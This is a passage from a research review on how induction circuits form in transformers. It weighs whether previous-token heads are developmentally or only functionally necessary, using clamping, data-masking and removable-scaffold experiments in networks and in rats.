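Singh and colleagues also clamped one second-layer head to an imperfect induction pattern, for example with 70% of its attention on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one. The closer the pattern came to an even split, the more the smooth decline gave way to the usual plateau and drop, as the network learned to rely on its other heads. But when the clamped head attended *only* to the wrong label, the smooth decline returned. The network copied both labels and then subtracted the wrong one. When there are only two labels, a head that reliably attends to the wrong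 one provides as much information as a head that attends to the right one. So a quick start after supplying a component shows that the component's information was useful, but the network may be using it in a circuit quite unlike the normal one.

The clamps also help explain delays unrelated to previous-token heads. More image classes slow the matching subcircuit but not copying, while more labels slow copying but not matching. Both delays persist when the first layer is supplied, so a late transition on a harder data set is poor evidence that previous-token heads formed late.

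### A trained first layer from another network

Singh and colleagues transplanted trained first-layer weights from three donor networks into a recipient, and the results show how much Step 3 matters. All three donors had learned the task, and their first layers did Steps 1 and 2 well, but the recipient learned far faster with the layer from the donor that shared its random seed. That donor's first layer had been trained alongside a second layer that started with the same weights as the recipient's second layer.

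Unlike that recipient, a network that received previous-token heads only for the test couldn't keep learning after the transplant, so a low $P(0,1)$ might reflect only mismatched subspaces.

### Which part grows first

Why would a perfect previous-token pattern help so little? One answer comes from the order in which the parts grow. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* studies sequences of $N$ pairs, each an item followed by its label, with one of the items repeated at the end as a query. The model has to give that item's label. Three numbers describe the induction head in its simplified two-layer transformer:

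- $\alpha$ sets how strongly each label attends to the item just before it, which is the previous-token role.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the query attends to positions where the first layer has written a matching item.
- $\gamma$ sets how strongly the output passes on the label that the query attends to.

The induction head forms even when only these three numbers can change, so the other 16 numbers that describe the model don't have to change. This doesn't show that each of the three depends on the others, since all three were free to grow.

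The paper also proves that if all three numbers start at zero, the inputs are at right angles to one another, and the query always concerns the last pair, then $\gamma$ passes one half first, $\beta$ second and $\alpha$ last. The time $\gamma$ takes grows in proportion to $N$, while the times for $\beta$ and $\alpha$ grow in proportion to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time the whole head takes to form.

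Previous-token attention comes last, although it does the first step of the finished computation. The reason is that an untrained attention layer still returns something, namely an average of everything up to the current position:

1. With both layers untrained, the query receives an average of the whole context. The correct label makes up a small part of this average, so passing the average on is slightly better than giving no answer. This trains $\gamma$.
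2. Once the output passes labels on, it pays for the query to attend to the right one. The untrained first layer has already left a faint mark there. The last label sits at position $2N$, so the item before it makes up $1/(2N)$ of the average at that position, and none of the earlier labels contains the item at all. This trains $\beta$, though slowly, because the mark is faint.
3. With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in place, any sharpening of the first layer's attention improves the answer at once, and $\alpha$ grows quickly.

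This may be why clamping Step 1 changed so little for Singh and colleagues. Their sequences contain only two pairs. With evenly spread attention, the right label's mark of the query image is stronger than the other label's by a quarter of full strength, whichever image is the query. Perfect attention makes this difference only four times as large. With 500 pairs, the corresponding mark would be a thousandth of full strength, and a ready-made previous-token pattern could help far more. The small effect of that clamp should therefore not be generalized to language models with long contexts.

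### Holding the first layer back in the three-number model

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads* reports no run with $\alpha$ held at zero, but the model is simple enough to work out what would happen. Suppose there are 16 pairs and $\alpha$ stays at zero throughout training, so that the first layer goes on averaging. The query's attention to position $t$ is proportional to $e^{\beta x_t}$, where $x_t$ is the share of the query item in what the first layer wrote there. This share is 1/32 at the correct label, 1/31 at the item just before it, 2/33 at the query itself, and zero everywhere else. With $w_t$ for the resulting attention weights, the loss is

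$$L = (1-\gamma w_{\text{label}})^2 + \gamma^2 (w_{\text{item}} + w_{\text{query}})^2 + \gamma^2 \sum_{\text{others}} w_t^2$$

The lowest loss the network can reach is about 0.94, at $\beta \approx 25$ and $\gamma \approx 1.05$. An output of zero would have a loss of 1, so the network has barely learned the task. But $\beta$ has become very large, because such a faint mark has little effect on attention unless $\beta$ is large. If the researcher supplies perfect previous-token attention for the test, the share at the correct label rises from 1/32 to 1. The query then puts nearly all its attention there, and the loss falls to about 0.003 without any further training.

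If the researcher instead suppresses the first layer by setting its output to zero, all the shares $x_t$ are zero. Changing $\beta$ then doesn't affect the loss, so $\beta$ stays at 0 throughout training. Supplying the previous-token pattern for the test doesn't help, because a query with $\beta = 0$ attends equally to every position.

| First layer during training | Loss at test, still suppressed | Loss at test, pattern supplied |
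|---|---|---|
| Averages all positions so far | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Output set to zero | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Under the first kind of suppression, the rest of the circuit forms without previous-token attention, so that attention is functionally but not developmentally necessary. Under the second kind, the first layer's output is both functionally and developmentally necessary. An onset plot would not distinguish these cases, because the network fails for as long as either kind of suppression lasts.

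The matching step thus needs some trace of the preceding item to learn from, but the trace can be very weak, and a previous-token head need not have formed. Completely silencing a head removes its trace, while only preventing it from focusing on the previous token leaves the trace in place, so the two interventions could lead to opposite conclusions about the same head. Real networks are more complicated because their first-layer heads start with uneven attention patterns, several heads leave traces at once, and training on other predictions also affects the same weights. Even completely silencing one head would therefore leave traces from the others.

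### Previous-token information in an untrained network

A large network shows some sign of this readiness to match. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* compares a billion-parameter language model at random initialization and at step 5,000 of training. At step 5,000, layer 4 contained strong previous-token heads, but no head in that layer or below it matched prefixes strongly. The researchers inserted the trained checkpoint's layer 4 output into the untrained network and measured prefix matching in the later heads, all of which still had random weights.

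The highest prefix-matching score in the network rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest after the insertion also ranked among the top five when the ordinary model finished training. Random weights make a few heads attend slightly more to positions where the first layers have marked a match, and training apparently builds on those heads.

A score of 0.122 is far below the 0.8 or more that a dozen heads in this model reach during normal training, so the later layers still have most of their learning to do. The inserted output also contained everything else layer 4 passes on, including whatever the model had learned about word fragments and common phrases by step 5,000. Inserting the output of an earlier layer, which has no strong previous-token head, would have shown how much of the rise was due to previous-token information. Nobody trained the network after the insertion,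 so the test doesn't show whether induction would have formed sooner.

The same paper gives a reason to expect previous-token heads in language models even if induction never forms. Tokenisers split many words into fragments, and a model has to recombine the fragments before it can use the word, which requires information about the previous token. By contrast, the two small models described above receive a loss only on the final answer. Their previous-token heads have no use except in induction, and the training signal can reach them only through the induction head.

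### The order in language models

This difference probably explains why language models show the opposite order of growth. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, tracked three operations in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters: binding a token to the one before it, matching, and carrying the matched content to the output. Binding became usable first. At a stage when the model still showed little matching under ordinary training, binding already worked. (Their formal probe varies the distance between the two tokens from prompt to prompt, so it covers a somewhat broader ability than looking exactly one token back.)

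None of the highest-ranked heads early in training were still among the highest-ranked at the end. A researcher who identifies a previous-token head at the end of this run and suppresses it from the start of another might therefore suppress a head that played no part in the transition.

The fact that binding forms before matching is compatible with all three kinds of need. Binding might have made matching learnable, or it might have been easier to learn and useful for other reasons. Some ablations in smaller models show that matching uses binding from early on. In models with 160 million parameters, after only 100 million tokens of training, removing the binding step eliminated nearly all of the preference for the correct match on web text, mathematics and code. But each of these ablations tests only functional necessity at one checkpoint.

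Chen and colleagues come closest to testing developmental order in an experiment that varies the order of the training data. They selected one set of texts that exercise binding and matching together and another that mainly exercise matching. They then trained three models with 160 million parameters on the same texts in different orders and compared their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) after 2.5 billion tokens.

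| Order of the selected texts | Perplexity overall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Binding and matching together, then matching | 7.669 | 41.42 |
| Interleaved | 7.687 | 41.37 |
| Matching, then binding and matching together | 7.702 | 41.28 |

The order that starts with binding does better overall, but by only 0.4% over the reverse order, and the ranking reverses on web text. Each order was run only once. When Chen and colleagues repeated a related comparison from three random starting points, the benefit ranged from 1.0% to 1.6%, a spread larger than the 0.4% difference here. All three models were also trained on every text by the end, and binding forms readily on ordinary text. At most, the experiment suggests that practising binding early helps slightly.

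### Taking away the reason to form the circuit

Only one of these interventions stops the circuit from forming, and it works through the data. Wang and Murfet trained two-layer language models with 3 million parameters and no MLP blocks, and changed the loss weight of the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. These tend to be tokens that repeat an earlier pair, such as the fragments of a rare biological term when the term reappears. They trained four models at each of the weights 0, 1, 2 and 4.

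At a weight of zero, almost no induction heads formed. At the ordinary weight of 1, a model typically had one and sometimes two. At a weight of 4, it often had three, and they formed sooner. Previous-token scores were also lower at a weight of zero and rose earlier at the higher weights.

Since both halves of the circuit weakened together, the experiment can't show that either half needs the other. Perhaps no induction head forms without a reward for induction, so previous-token heads lose the main component that uses their output. Or the missing reward may weaken previous-token heads directly, because the fragments of a rare term are also the tokens for which the previous fragment is most informative. The reweighting also targets more than repetition, since Wang and Murfet found that the direction they used in the data contrasts repeated pairs with word endings.

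Removing the reward for induction lowered the previous-token scores, so in a small attention-only model, the previous-token head seems to depend on the demand for induction at least as much as induction depends on it. Two numbers that can grow only through their product depend on each other in the same way. The result is evidence against the simple picture in which previous-token heads form entirely for other reasons and an induction head later makes use of them. The scores would probably fall less in a larger model where previous-token heads are needed to assemble words, which would be useful to test.

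Wang and Murfet set the weights at the start and never restored them. If a model had trained for thousands of steps without the reward and then received it, it might have formed the circuit quickly or slowly, depending on how much of the circuit was already in place.

### In what sense a prerequisite?

None of these studies reports a training run that directly suppresses previous-token heads while leaving the rest of the network and the data unchanged, or one that suppresses the heads and later releases them. The evidence on learning comes from supplying the heads' function, observing the order in which parts of the circuit develop, and changing the data.

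People who call previous-token heads a prerequisite for induction may mean any of several claims, some much better supported than others. The weakest is that the finished circuit contains the previous-token role. The ablations and the lower bound on one-layer transformers support this claim well, and the smeared-key models are consistent with it. It concerns how the circuit runs, and would hold even if the role had no effect on how anything else was learned.

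A stronger claim is that the matching step can't start to be learned until something passes on information about the preceding token. This is very likely true of ordinary attention, because a head whose keys contain no such information gets no gradient toward matching on it. This is a form of developmental necessity, but the requirement is easy to meet. In the three-number model, the blurred average from an untrained layer is enough, and nearly every real network has something similar from the first training step.

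The word "prerequisite" most naturally suggests the strongest claim, that a previous-token head has to form first and that this then allows the induction head to form. The proof for the three-number model contradicts this as a general rule, since matching there always grows before previous-token attention does. In Singh and colleagues' network, supplying the attention pattern in advance hardly sped up the transition, which would be surprising if the lack of that pattern had been delaying it. The language models in *What Should Data Teach?* do show the predicted order, but the only experiment that varied the order of practice found a difference of less than half a per cent.

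On present evidence, previous-token heads are a prerequisite mainly in the sense that they are part of the finished mechanism. Sharper heads probably also help the model learn the matching step faster, especially in long contexts, where the untrained trace is faint. We do not yet know whether a language model would fail to learn matching without them. The first-layer calculation suggests that the answer could depend on whether the suppression silences the heads or only keeps them unfocused.

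## Aids that a network needs while learning and can later lose

The clearest evidence of developmental necessity comes from systems that fail to learn an ability without a component but keep it if they lose the component later. The best-known experiment with this outcome used rats.

### Rats that lost their motor cortex before or after training

Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, rewarded rats for pressing a lever twice with a set delay between presses. With practice, each rat developed its own stereotyped sequence of movements that filled the delay. Kawai and colleagues removed the motor cortex, which most researchers thought produced such learned movements, from some rats before training and from others after it. Each trained rat still performed its own sequence on the first day back. The rats that lost their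 motor cortex before training never developed one.

Ölveczky (2015), in *Neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*, reports the results of this experiment from his laboratory. The target delay was 700 milliseconds. Of 11 rats trained before surgery, only one did significantly worse afterward. Another 11 had the surgery before training and failed to learn the task. The comparison group was 15 intact rats.

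In the notation used earlier, $P(1,0)$ is high and $P(0,0)$ is low, so the motor cortex is developmentally but not functionally necessary for this skill. This conclusion doesn't require $P(0,1)$, which nobody could measure because a removed motor cortex can't be restored.

In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) report two further experiments on the same task. The results make it less likely that the learning deficit came simply from losing a large piece of brain, which might make an animal worse at learning anything. In the first experiment, they removed the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, before training. Those rats learned in about 14,400 trials on average, not significantly different from the controls' 18,600. In the second, they silenced only the motor cortex neurons that project to the dorsolateral striatum,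 a deeper region that rats need for this skill. Although this silenced only roughly half of those neurons in the treated area, none of the rats reached the learning criterion in 30,000 trials, and some continued to 60,000 and still failed. Silencing the same neurons in trained rats did not affect performance.

The longer budget is only about three times what the controls needed, so these results don't rule out extremely slow learning.

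Wolff and colleagues also looked for where the brain stores the skill. They injected trained rats with a drug that reverses the strengthening of synapses. The drug had no lasting effect in the motor cortex, but in the dorsolateral striatum it returned the rats' performance to roughly its level early in training, and they needed about 24,700 trials to relearn the task. This fits Kawai and colleagues' suggestion that the motor cortex trains deeper circuits.

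The evidence is weaker for the paper's conclusion that rats need the neurons running from the thalamus to the same part of the striatum both to learn the skill and to perform it. Silencing these neurons in trained rats destroyed the skill, and further training didn't restore it. Wolff and colleagues take this as strong evidence, but the neurons were still silent when the rats were tested again. Rats that needed them only to perform the skill would also have failed, however much they had relearned.

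### Long practice and flexible use

Kawai and colleagues' result doesn't extend to every movement. In Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), Ölveczky says that many mammals, including humans, need the motor cortex for fine, dexterous movements. Even for a single movement, the need for the motor cortex can change with practice.

In *Disengagement of motor cortex from movement control during long-term learning*, Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues (2019) trained mice for 60 days to push a joystick into a target zone. On some days, they used light to switch off the motor cortex in about 12% of trials, chosen at random.

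| Days of inactivation | Stage of learning | Effect of switching off the motor cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | Still improving | Severe impairment |
| 20 to 25 | Just reached expert level | Smaller but significant impairment |
| 61 to 69 | Long-practised | No significant impairment |

The mice reached expert level on about day 23 and performed about equally well from then on. An ablation on day 23 would therefore have shown that the motor cortex was functionally necessary, but an ablation on day 61 would have shown that it was not. So $P(1,0)$ depends on how long training continues after the ability appears. Hwang and colleagues did not test whether mice could learn the movement without a motor cortex, so this experiment shows that functional necessity faded but provides little evidence about developmental necessity.

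Training time alone doesn't determine when dependence on the motor cortex ends. Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement of Motor Cortex during Long-Term Learning Tracks the Performance Level*, trained mice to move a joystick in two directions over the same weeks. Most mice became more consistent in one direction. Switching off the motor cortex made them enter the wrong target significantly more often only in the less consistent direction. The researchers did not choose which direction became more consistent, so whatever made that direction easier might also have made it less dependent on the motor cortex.

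*The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution* (Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues, 2024) did control what the animals practised. Rats pressed three levers in a fixed order until the sequence became automatic. Six rats trained only on this sequence, and after losing their motor cortex, five of them returned to their earlier level within days. Seven others also practised a flexible task in separate sessions, where lights showed which lever to press next. Before surgery, both groups performed the fixed sequence equally well and had learned it in a similar number of trials. After surgery, the rats that had also learned the flexible task performed the fixed sequence no better than chance, and extended training didn't restore their performance.

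Mizes and colleagues reproduced the difference in a simulated network with a "cortical" and a "subcortical" module. The subcortical module receives information about past movements but not about the lights. If the levers always come in the same order, past movements are enough to predict the next lever, and the subcortical module gradually takes over. If the same movement can be followed by different levers in different tasks, past movements are no longer enough, and the network continues to depend on its cortical module. A network may therefore be able to lose an aid after training on one task but not after training on that task plus another.

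### A positional bias that fades out

A comparable experiment on transformers comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that small networks did associative recall well with a positional bias but failed if they lost it at test or never had it. The bias enters the attention computation as an extra term:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + g(t)\,B_{i-j}$$

$S_{ij}$ is the score that the softmax turns into attention from position $i$ to position $j$. $B_{i-j}$ is a learned bonus that depends only on the distance between the two positions, and the gate $g(t)$ sets how strongly it counts at training step $t$. (Yang and colleagues also added a bias based on the similarity of the tokens, which made almost no difference on this task.)

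The main experiments compare different schedules for the gate. Except in the last row, every run lasted 3,600 steps:

| How the bias changed during training | Accuracy without the bias at test |
|---|---|
| Always available, at a strength the network learned | 0.095 |
| Never available | 0.091 |
| Half strength throughout | 0.114 |
| Half strength until step 600, then faded out by step 1,050 | 0.734 |
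| Faded evenly from half strength over the whole run | 0.617 |
| Half strength until step 600, then switched off | 0.097 |
| Half strength until step 1,050, then switched off | 0.293 |
| Always available, then 2,550 further steps without it | 0.178 |

If an accuracy of at least, say, 0.6 counts as having the ability, the bias meets the definition of developmental necessity within this budget, because the networks that gradually lost it could do the task without it.

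The network that lost the bias abruptly at step 1,050 scored 0.293, while the one that lost it gradually scored 0.734. The total amount of help cannot explain this gap, because the gate's strength summed over all steps was higher for the abrupt schedule (525) than for the fade (about 412). Training time without the bias cannot explain it either, since both networks had 2,550 such steps. The abrupt runs also varied widely, with a spread of 0.128 around their average.

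The exact timing and shape of the fade mattered much less. Starting it anywhere between steps 400 and 800 gave accuracies of 0.734 to 0.754. Three smooth curves, including a straight line, gave 0.749 to 0.764, but removing the bias in two jumps gave only 0.212. One other gradual curve gave inconsistent results across seeds, so gradual removal doesn't always work.

### Why gradual removal might work

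Yang and colleagues explain the difference with a standard argument about following a moving minimum. Let $\theta^*(g)$ be the weights at a local minimum of the loss when the gate has strength $g$. The gradient there is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*(g),\, g) = 0$$

This holds at every $g$ along the path, so differentiating with respect to $g$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dg} + A = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{dg} = -H^{-1}A$$

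$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and $A$ is the rate at which the gradient changes with the gate. If the loss curves clearly upward in every direction, a small change in the gate moves the minimum only slightly, and the weights can reach it in a few training steps. A sudden change can leave the weights far from the new minimum, where the gradient may not point toward it.

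This can only partly explain why smooth fades do better than jumps. It assumes that the network finds a good solution with the bias and then follows it as the bias weakens. But networks that kept the bias at half strength for the whole run scored only 0.164, even with the bias active at test. The network in the main experiment had trained at half strength for only 600 steps when the fade began, so it had probably learned little that it could carry over.

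The internal measurements also suggest that most of the circuit formed late. Yang and colleagues examined three runs every 300 steps. Step 1,200 was the first checkpoint at which removing the most important head lowered accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, and step 1,500 was the first at which a head put substantial attention on the correct answer. They conclude that the circuit consolidated after the bias had gone. This is right for the attention measure, but the head's importance could have crossed the 3-point threshold at any time after the step-900 measurement, when the gate was still at about 0.17. Perhaps the bias first brings the weights to a point where retrieval is learnable, and each small reduction in the bias then creates an error that the network can correct by strengthening its own attention. These experiments don't test that explanation directly.

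### Dependence on an aid that stays

A network that always has an aid may come to rely on it, as the two-number model did with outside help, because the aid leaves little error to train a replacement. That model would have recovered soon after the help ended, but Yang and colleagues' networks did not. After 2,550 further steps without the bias they scored only 0.178, although they still scored 0.619 when the bias was switched back on. The bias had left them in a state from which the unaided solution was hard to reach. But this experiment removed the bias late and abruptly, and Yang and colleagues don't report fading it out of a network that had finished training. The dependence may therefore be lasting, or it may end if the bias is withdrawn more slowly.

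A network's dependence on an aid also doesn't show that it needed the aid to learn. Networks learn linear regression nearly as well without the bias, but those that always had it came to rely on it. Fading the bias out gave an error of 0.0646, only slightly below the 0.0722 of networks that never had it. Yang and colleagues suggest that recall is different because its gradients are sparse until some head has learned where to attend, whereas linear regression provides a usable signal from the start.

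The mice in the joystick experiment stopped depending on their motor cortex without permanently losing it. Mizes and colleagues' model suggests a possible reason. In the model, rewards reinforce whatever movement the whole system makes, and the subcortical module learns to produce that movement itself, so it can keep learning after the cortical module gets the movement right. In Yang and colleagues' transformers, all the weights learn from one shared error, which shrinks as soon as any part of the network solves the task. If this is the relevant difference, ordinary gradient descent should produce lasting dependence more readily than a system in which one part learns to imitate the whole.

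An aid can even become a hindrance. Switching the bias back on after it had faded out lowered accuracy from 0.734 to 0.694 in the small networks, and from 0.731 to 0.432 in networks with about 265,000 parameters.

### Necessary, or necessary within 3,600 steps?

The 3,600-step budget was only about 2.4 times as long as the successful faded runs took to start attending to the correct answer. The experiment doesn't rule out facilitation, because a facilitator as strong as the ready-made factor in the three-number model would have produced the same results.

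The bias also differs from a previous-token head. It gives every head in both layers its own table of bonuses, which can favour any distance, and it doesn't copy a token's identity anywhere. It may well help some heads attend to the previous token, which would be useful when each value comes right after its key, but Yang and colleagues did not test a bias restricted to that distance. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about the induction circuit. Their most relevant task asks for the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Networks that gradually lost the bias scored between 0.830 and 0.969 on this task without it, depending on how often tokens repeated. Smeared keys, by contrast, stay in the architecture.

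### A memory read-out that speeds up learning

On another recall task, an aid that seemed necessary turned out only to facilitate learning when training ran longer. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) studies a small recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time and keeps a running memory instead of looking back with attention. The task is again associative recall, but the pairs are scattered among distracting tokens. The network's memory is a matrix $C$. For each token, the network adds a product of key and value to $C$, and it reads the memory by multiplying $C$ by a query.

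Because 80% of the tokens are noise, a few strong directions soon dominate the matrix. Like any matrix, it can be written as $C = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ contains the strengths of its directions. The aid replaces $C$ with an approximation to $UV^\top$, in which all directions have about the same strength, but only when the network reads from it. Weak associations then contribute as much to the output as strong ones, and gradients from different batches agree about twice as well in the weights used for reading.

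A run stays at about 3% accuracy for hundreds or thousands of steps, then rises abruptly to 90% or more. Under the original settings, 9 of 16 seeds solved the task by step 2,000 with the aid, compared with 3 of 16 without it.

The aid can usually be removed after a network has learned the task. When Aquino-Michaels switched it off in the nine successful networks, seven still solved the task, though average accuracy fell from 97% to 88%. Gradual removal worked better. In a group trained with a constant learning rate, 12 of 16 networks succeeded when the aid was faded out over the last 30% of training, with an average accuracy of 98.4%. When the fade began only after a network had learned the task, 13 of 16 succeeded, as many as with the aid left in place, and their average accuracy was 99.6%.

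Because the aid is a fixed computation with nothing to learn, Aquino-Michaels could also measure $P(0,1)$ by adding it at test to networks trained without it. Twelve of the failed networks were at chance, and all of them stayed at chance with the aid. The failed networks had still learned part of the task, since a simple linear decoder could recover about 52% of the stored values from their memories, compared with about 5% when it used the wrong key. They mainly lacked the ability to form queries that retrieved what they had stored, and adding the better read-out at test didn't give them that ability.

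So far this looks like developmental necessity in most seeds. But the original learning rate fell to zero by step 2,000, which made a late transition almost impossible. Changing only the learning rate had a large effect:

| Training without the aid | Seeds that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Learning rate falls to zero by step 2,000 | 3 of 16 by step 2,000 |
| Learning rate falls to zero by step 4,000 | 11 of 16 by step 2,000, 13 by step 4,000 |
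| Constant learning rate | 8 of 16 by step 2,000 |
| Constant learning rate, longer run | 14 of 16 by step 12,000 |

Each step takes about six times as long with the aid, so 2,000 steps with it take about as long as 12,000 without it. More networks therefore learned without the aid in the same computing time. By the definitions used here, the aid facilitates learning. Aquino-Michaels estimates that, across a range of settings with constant learning rates, it multiplied the chance of a transition at any given moment by 6.4 (95% interval 3.5 to 11.7).

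A researcher who had tried only one of those settings could easily have concluded that the network needed the aid. On a harder version of the task at the lowest learning rate, none of 8 seeds succeeded without the aid and 6 of 8 did with it. At three times that learning rate, the network could solve the same version without the aid. Yang and colleagues use a different architecture and a recall task, but they report no comparable test of longer runs or other learning rates for networks that never had the bias.

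Normalization layers, which rescale activations separately for each token, can also be temporary. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes a method that gradually replaces them with fixed scaling. By default the method keeps the final normalization layer, because without it the network can reduce its loss just by inflating its outputs. That layer can also be removed if an extra loss term takes over its function during training by holding the outputs to a fixed scale.

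### Is the middle of training the worst time to lose an aid?

Losing an aid halfway through training might be worse for a network than never having it, if the network has come to depend on the aid and can't yet do without it. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* reports this pattern in a simulated network of 2,000 spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. The network also has 40 cells that carry the input toward the output, bypassing the recurrent connections among the other neurons. It is trained to tell two patterns of activity apart.

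With these cells, 49 of 50 networks learned the task within 50 epochs, compared with 35 of 50 without them. Most networks that learned with the cells didn't need them afterwards. Of 20 trained networks, 16 were unaffected when the cells were removed at test, three got slightly worse, and one fell from 98.9% to 62.0%.

In a separate experiment, *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* varied when the cells were removed:

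| Epoch of removal | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never had the cells) | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 | 1 |
| 25 | 12 | 1 |
| 50 (end of training) | 12 | 0 |

The paper concludes that the network falls into a "dependency trap" between epochs 5 and 25. This conclusion rests on four failures, two of them from the same seed. If four failures were distributed at random among these 62 runs, all four would be in the three middle rows about 12% of the time.

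The top row is also hard to reconcile with the larger experiment, in which 30% of the networks without the cells failed. At that rate, 13 runs would all succeed only about 1% of the time. If 30% is right for networks that never had the cells, never having them was worse than losing them midway through training, where 8–15% of the runs failed.

But the 30% figure may not be reliable either. Only 2 of the first 25 seeds failed without the cells, so 13 of the other 25 must have. A split that uneven would arise by chance only once or twice in a thousand experiments, so something besides the random seed may have differed between the two halves.

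The network that failed after losing the cells at epoch 25 had a best accuracy of 55.6%. If this is its best over the whole run, as the paper's definition of successful learning implies, the network had learned almost nothing in 25 epochs with the cells, so removing them can't have destroyed a skill. The same seed reached only 86.4% when it kept the cells to the end, so the network probably learned slowly and lost them too early.

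A trap of this kind is still plausible, since the cortico-cerebellar simulation described earlier showed one, but there are too few spiking-network results to show the same thing. It is also unclear what the aid was, because the paper has no comparison with plain connections from input to output. Any direct route might have made learning just as reliable, even without the special cells.

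## Do later abilities depend on an earlier transition having happened?

A network might need to go through one transition before it can go through another, just as some networks need a temporary aid. For example, learning to copy repeated text could prepare a language model to learn subtler things from its context, even if the finished model hardly uses copying when it does so. Olsson and colleagues encouraged this idea in 2022 by suggesting that many kinds of learning from context appear during the induction transition, when a model learns this copying.

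The later ability in question is usually few-shot learning, which means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". Induction can't supply this answer because "Cairo" doesn't occur in the prompt. The prerequisite hypothesis is that a model can learn such tasks only after the induction transition.

The four cells $P(i,j)$ still apply if $i$ records whether the transition happened during training and $j$ whether induction heads are present at test. A failure in the $P(0,0)$ cell is as ambiguous as before, but a success is much easier to interpret. If few-shot learning develops in a network that never had the transition and has no induction heads at test, the network did not need them to learn the ability or to use it. This conclusion depends mainly on whether the suppression worked.

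### Heads that used to be induction heads

Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis comes from tracking individual attention heads through training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. To find function-vector heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and insert the average. A head scores highly if inserting its average output raises the probability of the correct answer.

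Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads. The two kinds of head are correlated, so they also removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Induction heads that are not also function-vector heads are therefore not functionally necessary for few-shot learning in these models.

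The order of development looks more favourable to the hypothesis. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from function-vector to induction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone toward the more effective function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may combine induction with another function, and that their induction scores fall as they attend to more varied positions. They find this explanation harder to reconcile with their ablations, since removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did substantial damage.

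But the fact that some function-vector heads began as induction heads doesn't show that they had to. Training may convert induction heads because they already attend to useful places in the context and so need the least change. Without them, it might have converted other heads. Some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so a head doesn't have to start as an induction head, at least in a network that has induction heads elsewhere.

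The one-way pattern is also weaker evidence than it seems. Function-vector heads appeared about 15,000 steps after induction heads, so a head that changed function is unlikely to have started as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing the conjecture by removing induction heads during training.

Descent is easier to trace in a model that grows by copying its own layers. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, started one model with four layers and repeatedly duplicated blocks of layers until it had 36. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. Six of its twelve strongest function-vector heads likewise came from two ancestors. This descent results from the growth method, and an ordinary model of the same depth develops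 both kinds of head without it.

Function-vector heads again emerged later than induction heads and mattered more for few-shot tasks. However, removing a large share of the induction heads harmed few-shot learning more in the grown model, and in a model that applies the same block of layers twice, than in the ordinary one. How much few-shot learning relies on induction therefore depends partly on how a model acquires its depth.

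### Taking away the reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports the most direct test of the prerequisite hypothesis. The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters from the same initial weights on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one of them, the loss left out every position $j$ in the set

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\,j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j)\ \text{for some } i < j\,\}$$

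where $x_j$ is the token at position $j$. In A B C A B, this leaves out the second B, because the pair A B has occurred before and an induction head could predict it. The second A still counts, because C A is a new pair. The model reads the whole text as usual, but gains nothing from predicting the repeated pairs. The rule removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

The copying test used 25 random tokens followed by a repeat. By the end of training, the masked model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The gap had been wider at step 5,000, when the masked model scored 13.3% and the ordinary one 93.7%, so either the masked model slowly learned some copying or the ordinary model lost some.

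The abrupt transition also disappeared. In the ordinary model, prefix-matching scores spiked early in training, with 12 of the 128 heads rising above 0.8. In the masked model, only one head passed 0.8, and it took about 1,800 steps to develop. The masked model's loss curve had no sudden drop.

Removing almost a third of the training signal might harm copying regardless of which tokens are removed. To test this, the researchers trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens masked at random. It copied as well as the ordinary model, at 93.5%, and its loss on held-out text was nearly the same (2.70 against 2.67), while the original masked model's loss was 3.76. So the effect on copying came from which tokens the loss left out, not how many. This control run ended too early to compare with the final few-shot scores.

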